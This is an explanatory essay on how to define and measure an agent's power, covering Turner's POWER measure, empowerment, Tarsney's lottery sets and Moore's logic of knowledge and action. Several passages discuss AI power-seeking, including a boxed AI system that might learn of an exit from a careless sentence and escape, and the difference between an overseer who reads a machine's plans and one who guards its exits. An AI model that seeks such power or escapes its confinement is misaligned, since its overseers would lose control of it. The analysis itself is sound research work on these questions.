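# Decomposing an AI agent's power into physical capability, world-model accuracy and value judgement

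## What it takes to have an opportunity

In research on artificial agents, power usually means an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The agent may be a person, a robot, or a computer program that plans and acts by itself. Its power depends on which options, or courses of action, are open to it in a given situation. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about what makes an option open. Some ask only whether the agent could physically carry it out. Others also ask whether the agent could find out about it, or would see any point in it.

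In a short talk in June 2020, Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, described a person whom a dozen soldiers are about to shoot. Turner had been measuring power as average optimal value, which is how well the best possible course of action would serve a goal, averaged over many goals. By this measure the person is probably still quite powerful, although nobody would ordinarily say so. Human brains are not secure systems, so there is probably some strange sequence of movements that would incapacitate all the soldiers watching. The best plan for almost any goal would start with those movements and then pursue the goal itself.

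Commenters on the transcript disagreed about how likely such twitches are. One cited epilepsy as a sign that seeing something can disable a brain. Another found the idea plausible without calling it probable, and imagined that it would take something like backpropagation (the algorithm that trains neural networks) applied to a human mind. The same problem arises without such twitches. A stranger at a safe can press the same keys as the owner, so a measure that assumes the best possible sequence of key presses gives both the same score. Turner's diagnosis was that such opportunities are not "cognitively accessible", and the talk proposed measuring what the agent would achieve using its own way of deciding.

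The case suggests a thesis that goes further than the talk did. An option is a real opportunity for an agent only if it is physically possible, the agent can correctly infer it from its observations, and the agent judges it good. The person facing the soldiers meets the first condition, if the twitches exist, but fails the second, because nothing they can see or remember indicates which movements would work. They fail the third only as a result, since someone who doesn't know what the twitches would do has no reason to think them good, so the case is a poor test of the third condition alone. A better test is a prisoner who knows that the gate is open but stays because of a promise. Many people would say that this prisoner has an opportunity to escape and declines it.

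The thesis claims that each of three conditions is necessary, and any one of these claims could be false while the others are true. A single real opportunity that the agent could not have inferred would refute the second claim but not the first. The words "only if" do not imply the further claim that the three conditions are sufficient together. A counterexample to that claim would be an option that meets all three conditions but is still not open to the agent. Chess may provide one. The rules allow the winning move, the board shows everything a player needs to deduce it, and the player would welcome the win, but the deduction may take longer than the clock allows. Whether the player "can" infer the move then depends partly on search, the computation by which an agent finds a good plan.

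### Having, recognising and taking

Having an opportunity is different from recognising it or taking it. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the word "affordance" for what an environment makes possible for a particular person or animal. *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)* (Norman, 1999) notes that Gibson's affordances "do not have to be visible, known, or desirable". Read as an account of opportunity, that phrase keeps the thesis's condition of physical capability and rejects its conditions of world-model accuracy and value judgement. *Technology Affordances* (Gaver, 1991) gives the examples of a glass of water, which affords drinking to someone who is not thirsty, and a pit, which affords falling even when brush conceals it.

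Gaver also separated the existence of an affordance from the information available about it, which gives four combinations:

| | Information suggests the action | No information suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| The action is possible | Perceptible affordance | Hidden affordance |
| The action is not possible | False affordance | Correct rejection |

A vertical handle on a locked door is a false affordance because it suggests pulling, but pulling achieves nothing. The twitches and the pit under the brush are both hidden affordances in Gaver's sense. A careful walker might infer the pit from trampled ground, but no amount of care would reveal the twitches. The second condition of the thesis separates these cases because it covers what the agent could infer as well as what it can directly perceive.

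Recognising an opportunity can be hard even when evidence is plentiful. Louise Pryor's *Opportunity Recognition in Complex Environments* (1996) considers an agent that must respond too quickly to analyse how every detail of its situation bears on its goals. Pryor proposed a filter that picks out features that are easy to detect and tend to matter for what the agent can do. Such an agent will presumably miss some opportunities that a slower analysis would have found.

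Economists and other social scientists often use an agent's judgement to explain why the agent took an opportunity, but not why the agent had one. Jon Elster's chapter *Desires and Opportunities* starts with every action a person could conceivably perform. Physical, economic, legal and other constraints reduce these to an opportunity set, and the person's desires determine which action in that set counts as best. Elster adds that explaining what someone does often requires looking at their beliefs too, and that desires and opportunities sometimes affect each other.

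Other writers do build value into the definition, though usually a different sort of value. One example is the capability approach, a framework for assessing how well people's lives can go. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* defines capabilities as people's real opportunities to do and be "what they have reason to value". The later version defines them as what people can achieve "if they so choose", so the choice itself is not part of the capability. Even the earlier definition doesn't guarantee that the third condition is met, since people can have reason to value something without valuing it. The robotics paper *Find Out Why Reading This Paper is an Opportunity of Type Opp0* similarly ties opportunities to beneficial courses of action, and an action can be beneficial whatever the robot calculates.

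The third condition can also be made too strong. Suppose "good" means "best available" and the agent always does what it judges best. Then the only opportunities it ever has are the ones it takes, and a missed or declined opportunity is impossible by definition. That is hard to reconcile with the usual idea of power as a disposition, which an agent can have without exercising it. A defender of the thesis needs a weaker reading of "good", perhaps good relative to some goal the agent might have.

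### Two doors and a sign

A small example makes the remaining terms exact. Gold is behind one of two doors and coal is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely. A sign points to the gold 80% of the time and otherwise to the coal. The agent can open one door or walk away.

The *state* is how the world is, which here means whether the gold is on the left or the right. An *observation* is the part or indication of the state that the agent receives, which here is the direction the sign points. The *actions* are opening the left door, opening the right door and walking away. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does after each possible history of observations. "Open the door that the sign points to" and "open the left door wherever the sign points" are both policies. The agent's *world model* is its representation of what state it is in and what would follow from each action.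 It might represent the sign as reliable, useless, or a trick that usually points to the coal.

A *goal* is the outcome, or ranking of outcomes, that the agent pursues. The agent might want the gold, or the coal if its house is cold, and an assessment of power has to consider both goals. The *value* of a policy is how well it achieves a given goal on average, which in this example is its success rate. An *evaluation* is the agent's own judgement of how good an option is. An agent that misreads the sign's reliability may rate a poor policy highly. Its evaluation can also be wrong in other ways, such as by not fitting the goal.

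An agent that can reach both handles can certainly open the left door, but whether it can open the door with the gold depends on what kind of ability is meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. Anyone who happens to roll a six with a fair die had the simple ability to do so at that moment. The agent likewise has the simple ability to open the door with the gold, but it lacks full control over doing so because it has only an imperfect sign to go by. The entry also notes that intentional ability may come in degrees, and a success rate is one natural way to express the degree.

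### Decision processes

The formal setting for most of this work is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define by four components. There is a set of states S and a set of actions A. A transition function T gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R gives the immediate reward R(s, a) that the agent can expect for that action in that state. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so earlier history adds nothing; this is the Markov property. For a policy π, which in this setting assigns an action to each state, the value of being in state s is

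V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all the possible next states s′. In words, value is the reward now plus the average value of wherever the agent lands next. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one that gets the highest value from every starting state.

In an MDP the agent always knows the current state, so it would know where the gold is and the two-door problem would be trivial. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops the assumption that the agent knows the state. The agent instead receives observations, and an observation function gives the probability of each observation given the action taken and the resulting state. Since one observation may fit several states, a good agent keeps a *belief state*, a probability for each state the world could be in, and updates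 it after each action and observation.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the revision with a corridor of four squares, of which the third is the goal and the others look alike. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. The agent starts out giving equal probability to squares 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the east end, although it has seen nothing that distinguishes that square from squares 1 and 2.

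The same paper has an earlier version of the two-door example. A tiger is behind one door and a reward is behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the right door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. If the agent starts with no idea where the tiger is, the best long-run policy is to keep listening until the sounds from one side outnumber those from the other by two. If listening is only 65% accurate, the required lead rises to five, so the agent should behave quite differently even though the doors and rewards are the same. The gold-and-coal version is simpler because the agent loses no points by consulting the sign and can consult it only once.

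The thesis also has to account for agents whose model of the world is wrong, which partial observability does not cover. Kaelbling and colleagues look for the best behaviour given a complete and correct model. Their agent may not know where the tiger is, but it knows exactly how often listening misleads. Real agents can be wrong about that too. An agent that fails to get the gold may have had poor evidence, or it may have had decent evidence and misread it. Any full description therefore has to represent the world and the agent's model of it separately.

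### Power to and power over

Many social theorists use "power" for a relation between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) gives Robert Dahl's version, in which one person has power over another insofar as the first can make the second act differently from how they would have acted anyway. Others use "power" for the capacity to do things. Thomas Hobbes described it as a person's present means to obtain "some future apparent Good", where "apparent" refers to how the good looks to that person. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) uses this second sense for its formal measure, POWER, which is based on average optimal value.

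The two senses of power overlap. Some theorists treat power over others as one particular capacity, that of imposing one's will. Pamela Pansardi's *Power to and power over* (2012) goes further, arguing that power to do things also refers to social relations, which makes the two senses aspects of a single concept of social power. This is persuasive for the soldiers, whose power over their target consists largely in what they prevent the target from doing. It is less persuasive for an agent alone with two doors, who can still be more or less able to get the gold.

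### Why the split matters

Two agents can be equally weak for different reasons. After the 2020 talk, Rob Miles asked about an AI system confined to a box: if it can think of a good plan for getting out, doesn't it already have the power it would have outside? Turner agreed that this was the big issue with thinking about power in terms of optimal value. He suggested that an agent that believes escape is too hard would see itself as much more powerful only after someone let it out.

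Suppose observers know only that the system has stayed in its box. The box may have no exit, or it may have one that the system hasn't discovered or knows about but doesn't want to use. A better lock would help in the last two cases but is redundant in the first. If the system hasn't discovered the exit, it could learn about it from one careless sentence in a document. A system that doesn't want to leave could read the same sentence and stay until someone gave it a new goal.

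Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, make a related argument using a simulated agent whose beliefs, preferences and world model are separate components. The agent moves in a T-shaped maze, where it can go left, go right or first consult a cue. They conclude that as agents get better at gathering information to resolve ambiguity, external constraints lose their effect and control has to work through the agents' preferences. The task has only two steps, so the conclusion about governing AI systems rests much more on the argument than on the simulation.

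The distinction also matters to people who want to increase power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an objective that rewards AI systems for preserving and extending what humans can achieve. They calculate human power from a model of how people with limited rationality would behave, and they expect such a system to have an incentive to communicate well. If the model assumed optimal, fully informed humans, the system would have no such incentive, because telling people where the gold is would not increase the measured power of people who are assumed to know already.

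## Physical possibility

An outcome is physically possible for an agent in a given state if some sequence of the agent's actions would bring it about from there. If chance rules out a guarantee, possibility comes in degrees, measured by the highest probability of the outcome that any way of acting would achieve. The agent doesn't have to know which sequence works, or have any means of finding out. The stranger at the safe can physically open it, because they can enter the right six-digit code. The agent in front of the two doors can physically get the gold, even with its back to the sign, because if the gold is on the left, opening the left door gets it.

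### General and specific ability

The words "in a given state" matter because "can" has more than one sense. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz describes Jones, who is lost in the woods with a map on his phone and a dead battery. Jones can navigate by phone in the same sense that a pianist can play the piano when there is no piano around. But he can't use the map in the sense Schwarz calls the practical "can", which requires everything the act needs to be in place, both inside the agent and outside.

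Philosophers often call these general and specific ability. The political philosopher Peter Morriss made much the same distinction between "ability" and "ableness". A person's abilities are what they could bring about if certain conditions held, and their ableness is the smaller set of things they can bring about under actual conditions. Ableness, unlike ability, can be competitive. Two pianists in a room with one piano both have the ability to play a solo on it, but only one can do so at a time.

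The political theorist Keith Dowding thinks that the capabilities in the capability approach reduce to individual power, and that Morriss's distinction is relevant to measuring them. Morriss warned against reducing power to resources, an error he called the vehicle fallacy. Dowding replies that whether this is a fallacy depends on how one measures the resources. A charged phone is a resource, but how much it adds to Jones's power depends on conditions in the woods, such as whether there is a signal.

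A claim about real opportunities must be about specific ability. The formal measures below capture specific ability automatically because they evaluate a state, and the dead battery is part of that state. These measures also need a time horizon. If there is a charger in a hut an hour away, Jones cannot use the map now but can use it by this evening, and both statements describe specific abilities.

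### POWER

Turner and colleagues quantify physical possibility in Markov decision processes. For a given reward function R, V\*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from state s. They average V\*(s) over a probability distribution of reward functions, which represents the goals the agent might have.

This average has two defects as a measure of power. It includes R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can do nothing about. It also grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1, because the weights on successive rewards (1, γ, γ² and so on) add up to 1/(1−γ). Subtracting R(s) cures the first defect. The remaining weights add up to γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by the inverse of that sum cures the second:

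POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ · E[V\*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions. The result is a weighted average of future rewards under the best policy for each goal, on the same scale as the rewards themselves.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. An agent that can never leave its state receives the same reward r forever, so V\*(s) is r/(1−γ). Subtracting r leaves γr/(1−γ), and multiplying by (1−γ)/γ gives r again. The average of r is 1/2, so the trapped agent has a POWER of 1/2.

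Now suppose the agent can move in one step to any of three end states, where it must then stay. For each reward function, the best policy goes to the end state with the highest reward, so POWER is the average of the highest of three random numbers. With k numbers, the chance that all fall below x is x to the power k, so the average of the highest is k/(k+1). One reachable end state gives 1/2, two give 2/3 and three give 3/4. The gains shrink quickly, and going from 100 end states to 101 adds less than a ten-thousandth.

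POWER depends on how the agent can move between states as well as how many it can reach. Turner and colleagues include a state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighbouring state, from which it must return immediately. The agent can collect either state's reward, but the neighbour's only every other step. For a very patient agent (γ close to 1), this state's POWER is 7/12, between the scores for one reachable end state and two.

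The measure can overstate an agent's power because it finds the best policy separately for each goal, given the true transition function and the current state, and only then takes the average. An agent at the two doors would get full marks for both the goal of getting the gold and the goal of getting the coal, with or without a sign. Turner and colleagues themselves raise a similar objection, that one of the policies open to any reader picks the winning lottery ticket, but this doesn't mean the reader can win at will.

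They also construct an extreme case with 10^(10^10) actions. From one state, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. From a second state, one action leads to one outcome, another leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. If the outcomes are permanent and the rewards are uniformly distributed, the first state scores 2/3 and the second 3/4. An agent that has to learn by trying actions at random would soon find both outcomes from the first state, but would almost certainly find only one from the second.

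### Empowerment

An older measure, empowerment, doesn't use rewards. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as an alternative to utility functions that someone has to design and adjust for each case. The paper treats an agent's actions as messages sent through a communication channel, and its later sensor readings as the messages received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, in bits.

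The definition rests on mutual information. Let A be the agent's action and S the later observation. The entropy H(S) measures how uncertain the observation is, and H(S|A) measures the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The mutual information is the difference,

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A),

and empowerment is its maximum over all probability distributions that the agent's actions could have. The maximum is there because the amount of information that gets through depends on how often the agent uses each action. An agent that always did the same thing would send no information, however much it could have sent. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, point out, the maximising distribution describes potential influence and need not resemble anything the agent does.

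If every action has exactly one result, H(S|A) is zero and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stay still, and senses its own position. One step from an open square can end in five places, so empowerment there is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a dead end the agent can only stay or back out, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If walls surround it on all four sides, its empowerment is 0 bits. For sequences of five actions in a 10 × 10 maze, empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or about 11 to 46 reachable squares.

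In the two-door example, uncertainty about the state lowers empowerment. If the gold is known to be on the left, the agent's three actions lead to gold, coal and nothing, and empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If the calculation instead combines the two arrangements, opening either door gives gold or coal with equal probability. The agent then reliably controls only whether it opens a door, so empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that average empowerment over known states is never lower than empowerment calculated without regard to the state. Empowerment can also be calculated using the agent's own beliefs about the state.

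Empowerment counts only differences that the agent can sense, so it is not a purely physical measure. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can push. When the agent has no sensor for the box, every square has the same empowerment. Adding the sensor raises empowerment near the box, although the agent's actions still produce the same world states. The choice of sensor can also introduce some purpose, as in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), where the sensor selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control.

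Empowerment also depends on the number of steps chosen. Over one step, an agent in a tiny cell whose walls are just out of reach scores the same as an agent in an open field. Over enough steps, the agent in the 10 × 10 maze can reach all 100 squares from anywhere, so every square scores 6.64 bits. Turner and colleagues give an example where empowerment alternates as the number of steps switches between odd and even, and never settles on a value. POWER doesn't need a fixed number of steps, but it still requires choosing a discount factor.

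### Influence without achievement

The larger objection to empowerment is that its formula does not include goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways a robot could assist a person who has one of four goals and three time steps to act. In the first, the robot blocks every route to the goals but gives the person a board of seven switches. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes eight choices per step, 512 possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. In the second, the robot freezes the switches and leaves the routes to the goals open. The person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps or never move, which makes 13 possible histories and 3.70 bits. Empowerment is therefore higher in the first case, even though the person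 cannot reach any of the goals.

That environment is built to make the measure fail. In a fairer test, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which eight actions led with random probabilities to five outcomes and every outcome was a possible goal. They compared empowerment with a score that rises with people's chances of attaining their goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Empowerment is a rough guide to goal achievement when every outcome is a possible goal, but it can be a terrible one when people can influence outcomes that nobody wants.

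Another of their cases shows a limitation that POWER and empowerment share. A person pursues one of two goals through an interface that delivers the chosen goal 90% of the time. Someone then swaps the connections, but the person doesn't notice and keeps acting as before, so their success rate drops from 90% to zero. Neither POWER nor empowerment would change, because the person could still succeed as often as before by pressing the other button. That is the correct result for a measure of physical possibility, but it reveals little about how often someone who hasn't noticed the swap will succeed.

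### Where the agent ends

Both measures require a list of the agent's actions, which depends on where the boundary between the agent and its surroundings is drawn. For example, two people might be unable to raise their arms, one because of damaged nerves in the arms and the other because of damage to the part of the brain that sends the signals. If the agent ends where signals leave the brain, the person with nerve damage still has a full set of actions, though some no longer have any effect, while the person with brain damage has lost some actions. If the agent ends at the skin, both people have lost the action of raising their arms.

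The location of an injury doesn't by itself change how physically able someone is. An action with no effect adds no reachable outcome, so two people who differ only in where they are injured have the same POWER and the same empowerment, wherever the line between agent and environment is drawn. The location matters when judging how well an agent chooses among its options, separately from how many it has. A prisoner is no less intelligent for being in a cell, and by the same reasoning nerve damage shouldn't count against a person's skill in choosing. Whether damage to the brain's motor areas should count is much less clear. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) avoids the question by treating empowerment as a property of the whole interface between an embodied agent and its environment.

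The boundary causes more trouble when the fault lies in planning. Suppose a person's hands work perfectly, but a brain injury prevents them from planning any sequence of more than three key presses. If every sequence of signals that could leave a brain counts as available, this person can open the safe, and the person facing the soldiers can produce the strange twitches that would disable the soldiers. If the limits of the planning machinery count as physical facts about the situation, neither person can. A tight enough boundary would turn every failure of knowledge or motivation into a physical impossibility, leaving the thesis with only one condition.

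Schwarz's design for a robot offers a natural stopping place. Wires connect the robot's processor to its limbs, and a current in one wire usually raises the left arm. If the robot is next to a wall, the same current presses the arm against it, so it would be a mistake to list "raise the left arm" as one of the robot's options. Schwarz instead treats a set of basic motor commands as the options, and gives the robot beliefs about what each command is likely to cause in different circumstances, such as when a wall is in the way.

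Some cases are still disputed. Many philosophers hold that someone with a severe phobia of spiders cannot even will to touch one, which would make the phobia a limit on the person's options. Schwarz argues instead that a phobia is a kind of fear and works by making the option extremely unattractive, so the person can touch the spider but doesn't want to. If that is right, the phobia belongs under value judgement, and a change in what the person wants would be enough to change what they do.

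### What "could" means for a deterministic machine

An agent's physically possible options should include more than the one it takes, even if the agent is a deterministic program that produces only one output for a given internal state and inputs. If only that output counted as possible, physical possibility would coincide with actual behaviour, and a program that merely prefers to stay would count as just as incapable of leaving as one that is locked in.

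The same puzzle arises for people if the laws of nature are deterministic, since nobody can change the laws or the distant past. Schwarz gives the example of Jocasta, who believes that the universe obeys a particular set of deterministic laws. When asked whether it does, she truthfully answers yes. Suppose she had answered no. If the past stays the same, her answer must break the laws, so "no" would have been true. If the laws stay the same, the entire past must have been different, which causes the same problem when the question is about a past event. Neither way of imagining her answer explains the obvious fact that, by her own beliefs, she would have been wrong to say no.

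Schwarz suggests that a robot should represent each of its motor commands as having consequences but no causes, as if the command came from outside the physical world. This stops the robot from choosing a command merely because it prefers the kind of past that would have caused that command. Schwarz regards this picture of agency as a fiction, since real choices do have causes, but doubts that any workable alternative exists.

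The formal measures rely on the same device. The transition function of a Markov decision process gives the result of every action in every state, including actions that the agent never takes. Salge and colleagues base empowerment on the account of causation developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which one sets a variable from outside and looks at what changes. They also assume that whatever controls the actions is free to act and not bound by its usual strategy. "The agent could do X" then means that X would follow if something set the agent's actions in a certain way. With a computer program, a researcher can carry out this test literally by overwriting the program's output and letting the environment run. Determinism is no obstacle, because the test never asks whether the program would have chosen that output by itself. (So-called could/would/should algorithms go further and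 represent a set of alternative actions inside the program.)

The answer still depends on whether one sets the agent's motor command or its goal. Philosophers discuss a demon who watches an agent deliberate and blocks a certain choice whenever it sees the choice coming. If an experimenter sets the motor command directly, the demon sees nothing to block, so the option is open. If the experimenter instead gives the agent a new goal and lets it deliberate, the demon intervenes and the option is closed. Physical possibility, as defined here, corresponds to setting the command. A demon that waits for the command and then holds the arm down does make the option physically impossible, because its interference is part of what the command would cause. Likewise, an overseer who reads a machine's plans and one who guards its exits can prevent the same escape, but only the guard reduces what is physically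 possible in this sense.

### Which goals to average over

POWER is an average over a distribution of goals, and changing that distribution can completely change the ranking of states. Turner and colleagues note that if the only goal considered is to be in a certain state, that state has the highest possible POWER, even if it represents permanent shutdown.

Turner and colleagues reply by looking at many distributions together. They start with any distribution of rewards and form all the others that result from swapping which states get which rewards. Suppose that one state offers a copy of everything another state offers, after some relabelling of states, and something useful besides. They prove that the state with more options has the higher POWER in at least as many of these distributions as the other state does. This count gives every swapped version equal weight. But people who design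 AI systems don't choose reward functions at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be much more likely to occur in practice.

Suppose each setting of the switchboard's seven switches is a separate state with its own uniformly random reward. A very patient person at the switchboard can reach 128 settings and has a POWER of 128/129. With the switches frozen, the person can reach four goal states or stay put, and has a POWER of 5/6. POWER now leads to the same choice as empowerment. Unlike empowerment, POWER allows one to correct this mistake by attaching rewards only to the four outcomes the person might care about, but someone has to decide what those are.

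Higher POWER does not always mean a better position for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe a fork where the northern path leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the north-eastern path to a state with POWER 2/3. The northern state gives access to three end states, but the agent can reach two of them more directly by going north-east. With uniformly distributed rewards and a very patient agent, the north-eastern path is best for two thirds of the goals, because going north is better only when the third end state is the best one.

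### Ranking sets of lotteries

It may be possible to compare situations without choosing a distribution. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) represents an agent's position by a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. Each strategy open to the agent yields one lottery, and an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

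The comparison is clearest when every lottery available in position B is also available in position A, in which case A gives at least as much power as B. Tarsney shows that if A also offers something extra, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose A than B. If the lotteries of B lie strictly inside those of A, so that A extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose A. These results assume that the process generating the goals has no built-in bias between outcomes, but they assume very little else about it. Such inclusion is rare in practice, because most choices close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney therefore also allows positions to be compared after relabelling the outcomes, so that it doesn't matter which particular outcomes the agent controls.

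These sets also depend on information as well as physical capability, since a strategy can depend on what the agent learns along the way. Without the sign, an agent at the two doors can choose between an even chance of gold or coal and walking away with nothing. With the sign, it can also choose an 80% chance of gold or an 80% chance of coal. Tarsney points out that free information never removes a lottery from the set and may add some.

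Many pairs of positions remain unranked, and Tarsney proves that no refinement can rank them all while still predicting what agents with random goals would choose. The proof uses two positions that work for any number of outcomes. With four outcomes, an agent in the first position can rule out one outcome and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. In the second position, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and gets each of the others with probability 1/6.

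An agent that is content with any outcome except one disaster does better in the first position, where it can rule out the disaster and succeed for certain. In the second position, its chance of success is 5/6. An agent that wants exactly one outcome does better in the second position, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither agent is making a mistake, because protection against the worst outcome and a better chance of the best outcome are different kinds of power, and which is greater depends on the agent's goal.

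A single number still ranks the two positions, but the ranking depends partly on the chosen distribution of goals. If the four outcomes have independent values spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the best strategy achieves an average of exactly 0.6 in both positions, so they tie, although hardly any individual agent would be indifferent between them. The first position would score higher if more of the agents were easily pleased, and the second would score higher if more were demanding. Reporting results for each goal, or for each family of goals, keeps the information that averaging loses. A single number is safe to use when one set of lotteries contains the other, because the larger set then serves every goal at least as well.

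Tarsney notes that the gaps in the ranking matter less for absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so its set would contain every possible lottery, and no other position could serve any goal better. Something close to absolute power would be nearly as attractive to agents with most goals, unless they already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world with many competing agents, where gaining power usually means giving up other things, the ranking would have gaps more often.

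## Correct inference from observations

The stranger at the safe is physically able to enter the right six digits. But in an ordinary sense of "can", someone who doesn't know the digits can't open a combination safe. The thesis accounts for this with its second condition, correct inference from observations. The stranger sees only a keypad and a steel door, and can't infer from them which of the million possible codes is right.

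### Knowing what to do

The AI researcher Robert Moore used the safe to criticise the planning programs of the time in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action* (1985), which also appears in the technical report *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (1985). The designers of those programs usually assumed that an agent can achieve a goal if it is physically able to perform some action that would achieve it. Moore added that the agent must know which action to take. The stranger may be sure that entering the combination would open the safe but not know which action that is.

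Moore compares a usable description of an action to a computer program, which a machine can execute directly. "Dial 221-1111" is usable in this way, but "dial Smith's number" is usable only by someone who knows the number. Even moving a toy block takes knowledge, because a robot told to return someone's favourite block to its original position may not know which block to lift.

To make this exact, Moore considers every possible world, or way things might be, that is compatible with what the agent knows. Write K(…) for "the agent knows that …", which is true if the statement in brackets holds in all of those worlds. In the simplest case, the agent can achieve a result P by performing an action described as ACT if

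there is an action x such that K(ACT is x, and P would be true if the agent did x).

The words "there is an action x" stand outside the K, so the same x has to work in every world compatible with the agent's knowledge. If the owner knows that the code is 471903, entering 471903 opens the safe in all of those worlds. For the stranger, entering the code is a different action in different worlds, so no single x opens the safe in all of them.

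The knowledge condition is weaker for longer plans, because agents often learn what to do along the way. Moore requires only that the agent know what to do first and know that it will know what to do at each later step. Somebody who knows that the code is on a certain slip of paper can therefore open the safe by reading the paper, then entering the code.

Moore uses litmus paper to show how an agent can gain this kind of knowledge. An agent that dips the paper in a solution and sees it turn red can conclude that the solution is acid, provided it knows how the colour depends on the acidity. Someone who just finds red paper on a table learns nothing about the solution. An agent can draw an inference from an observation only if it has a model of how the observation came about.

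Moore assumes that agents draw every valid inference from what they know, and compares this to ignoring friction in physics. Under this assumption, an agent that has all the facts always finds the plan, although real agents sometimes fail to.

### Having a strategy and knowing which one it is

Logicians have developed formal languages for stating what agents can bring about. One of the best known, alternating-time temporal logic, can express that a group of agents has a strategy (these logicians' word for a policy) that guarantees a result whatever everyone else does. The original version assumes that the agents always know the current state.

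In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes show what goes wrong without that assumption. A banker sets the code of a safe inside a vault. A robber can enter the vault and type a code, but a wrong code shuts the door and traps the robber inside. The rule "type the correct code" assigns an action to every state and would open the safe every time, but the robber can't follow it because the vault looks the same whatever the code is.

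Most logicians in this field therefore accept only *uniform* strategies, which prescribe the same action in any two situations the agent cannot tell apart. They do so because an agent's choice can depend only on information that has reached it. If it reliably acted differently in two situations, something inside it would have to differ between them, and it could use that difference to tell them apart. It could choose by flipping a coin, but each action would still be equally likely in both situations.

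Uniformity is not enough, however. Suppose the banker has set the code to 23087 and gone to lunch. "Type 23087, whatever happens" is a uniform strategy, and it works. The robber even knows that some strategy of this kind works, but not which one. Jamroga and van der Hoek had earlier drawn attention to this difference between knowing that one has a suitable strategy and knowing the strategy itself. Let Q be the set of all situations that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one, including the actual one:

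| Claim | What has to be true | Robber at the safe |
|---|---|---|
| A winning strategy exists | Some uniform strategy succeeds from the actual situation | Yes |
| The agent knows that one exists | For each situation in Q, some uniform strategy succeeds from it | Yes |
| There is one that the agent knows to be winning | A single uniform strategy succeeds from every situation in Q | No |

Philosophers call the knowledge in the middle row *de dicto* and the knowledge in the bottom row *de re*. The two rows differ only in the order of "for each situation" and "some strategy", just as every lock having a key differs from one key fitting every lock. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) uses "weak uniformity" for the requirement in the top row and "strong uniformity" for a strategy that works from every starting point the agent cannot rule out.

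Jamroga and Ågotnes point out that the two weaker notions oddly let the robber gain an ability just by waiting, without learning anything. Before the banker chooses a code, the robber has no winning uniform strategy, since any fixed number might be wrong. Once the banker has chosen, such a strategy exists and the robber knows that it does. On the strongest notion, the robber lacks the ability both before and after, which is a good reason to think this notion matches the everyday "can".

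The agent that works out a strategy may not be the one that carries it out. Jamroga and Ågotnes mention a company that hires consultants to find a production plan. The company's staff may be unable to find the plan themselves, but they can carry it out once they have it. Whether the company already had the ability to increase production before it hired the consultants depends on whether hiring them counts as one of its options.

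### The argument for the condition

These analyses suggest an argument with four premises:

1. An agent has a real opportunity to achieve a result only if it could achieve the result by trying to, and not just by luck.
2. To do that, it must follow a policy that works, and it can follow only policies that prescribe the same action in situations it cannot tell apart.
3. It must settle on that policy because it has reason to expect the policy to work.
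4. Its only reasons are its observations and what it can infer from them, together with whatever it knew beforehand.

If all four premises are true, an agent has a real opportunity only when it can correctly infer what to do. Premise 2 is hard to deny, for the reason given above. Premise 4 is acceptable as long as "whatever it knew beforehand" includes knowledge that a designer or evolution built in.

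Premise 1 is more open to dispute, because people do say they have a chance to win the lottery. But they would add that the chance is tiny, and a defender of the premise can agree that luck provides a very small opportunity rather than none. The premise is then about how large an opportunity is, so the conclusion must also be a matter of degree.

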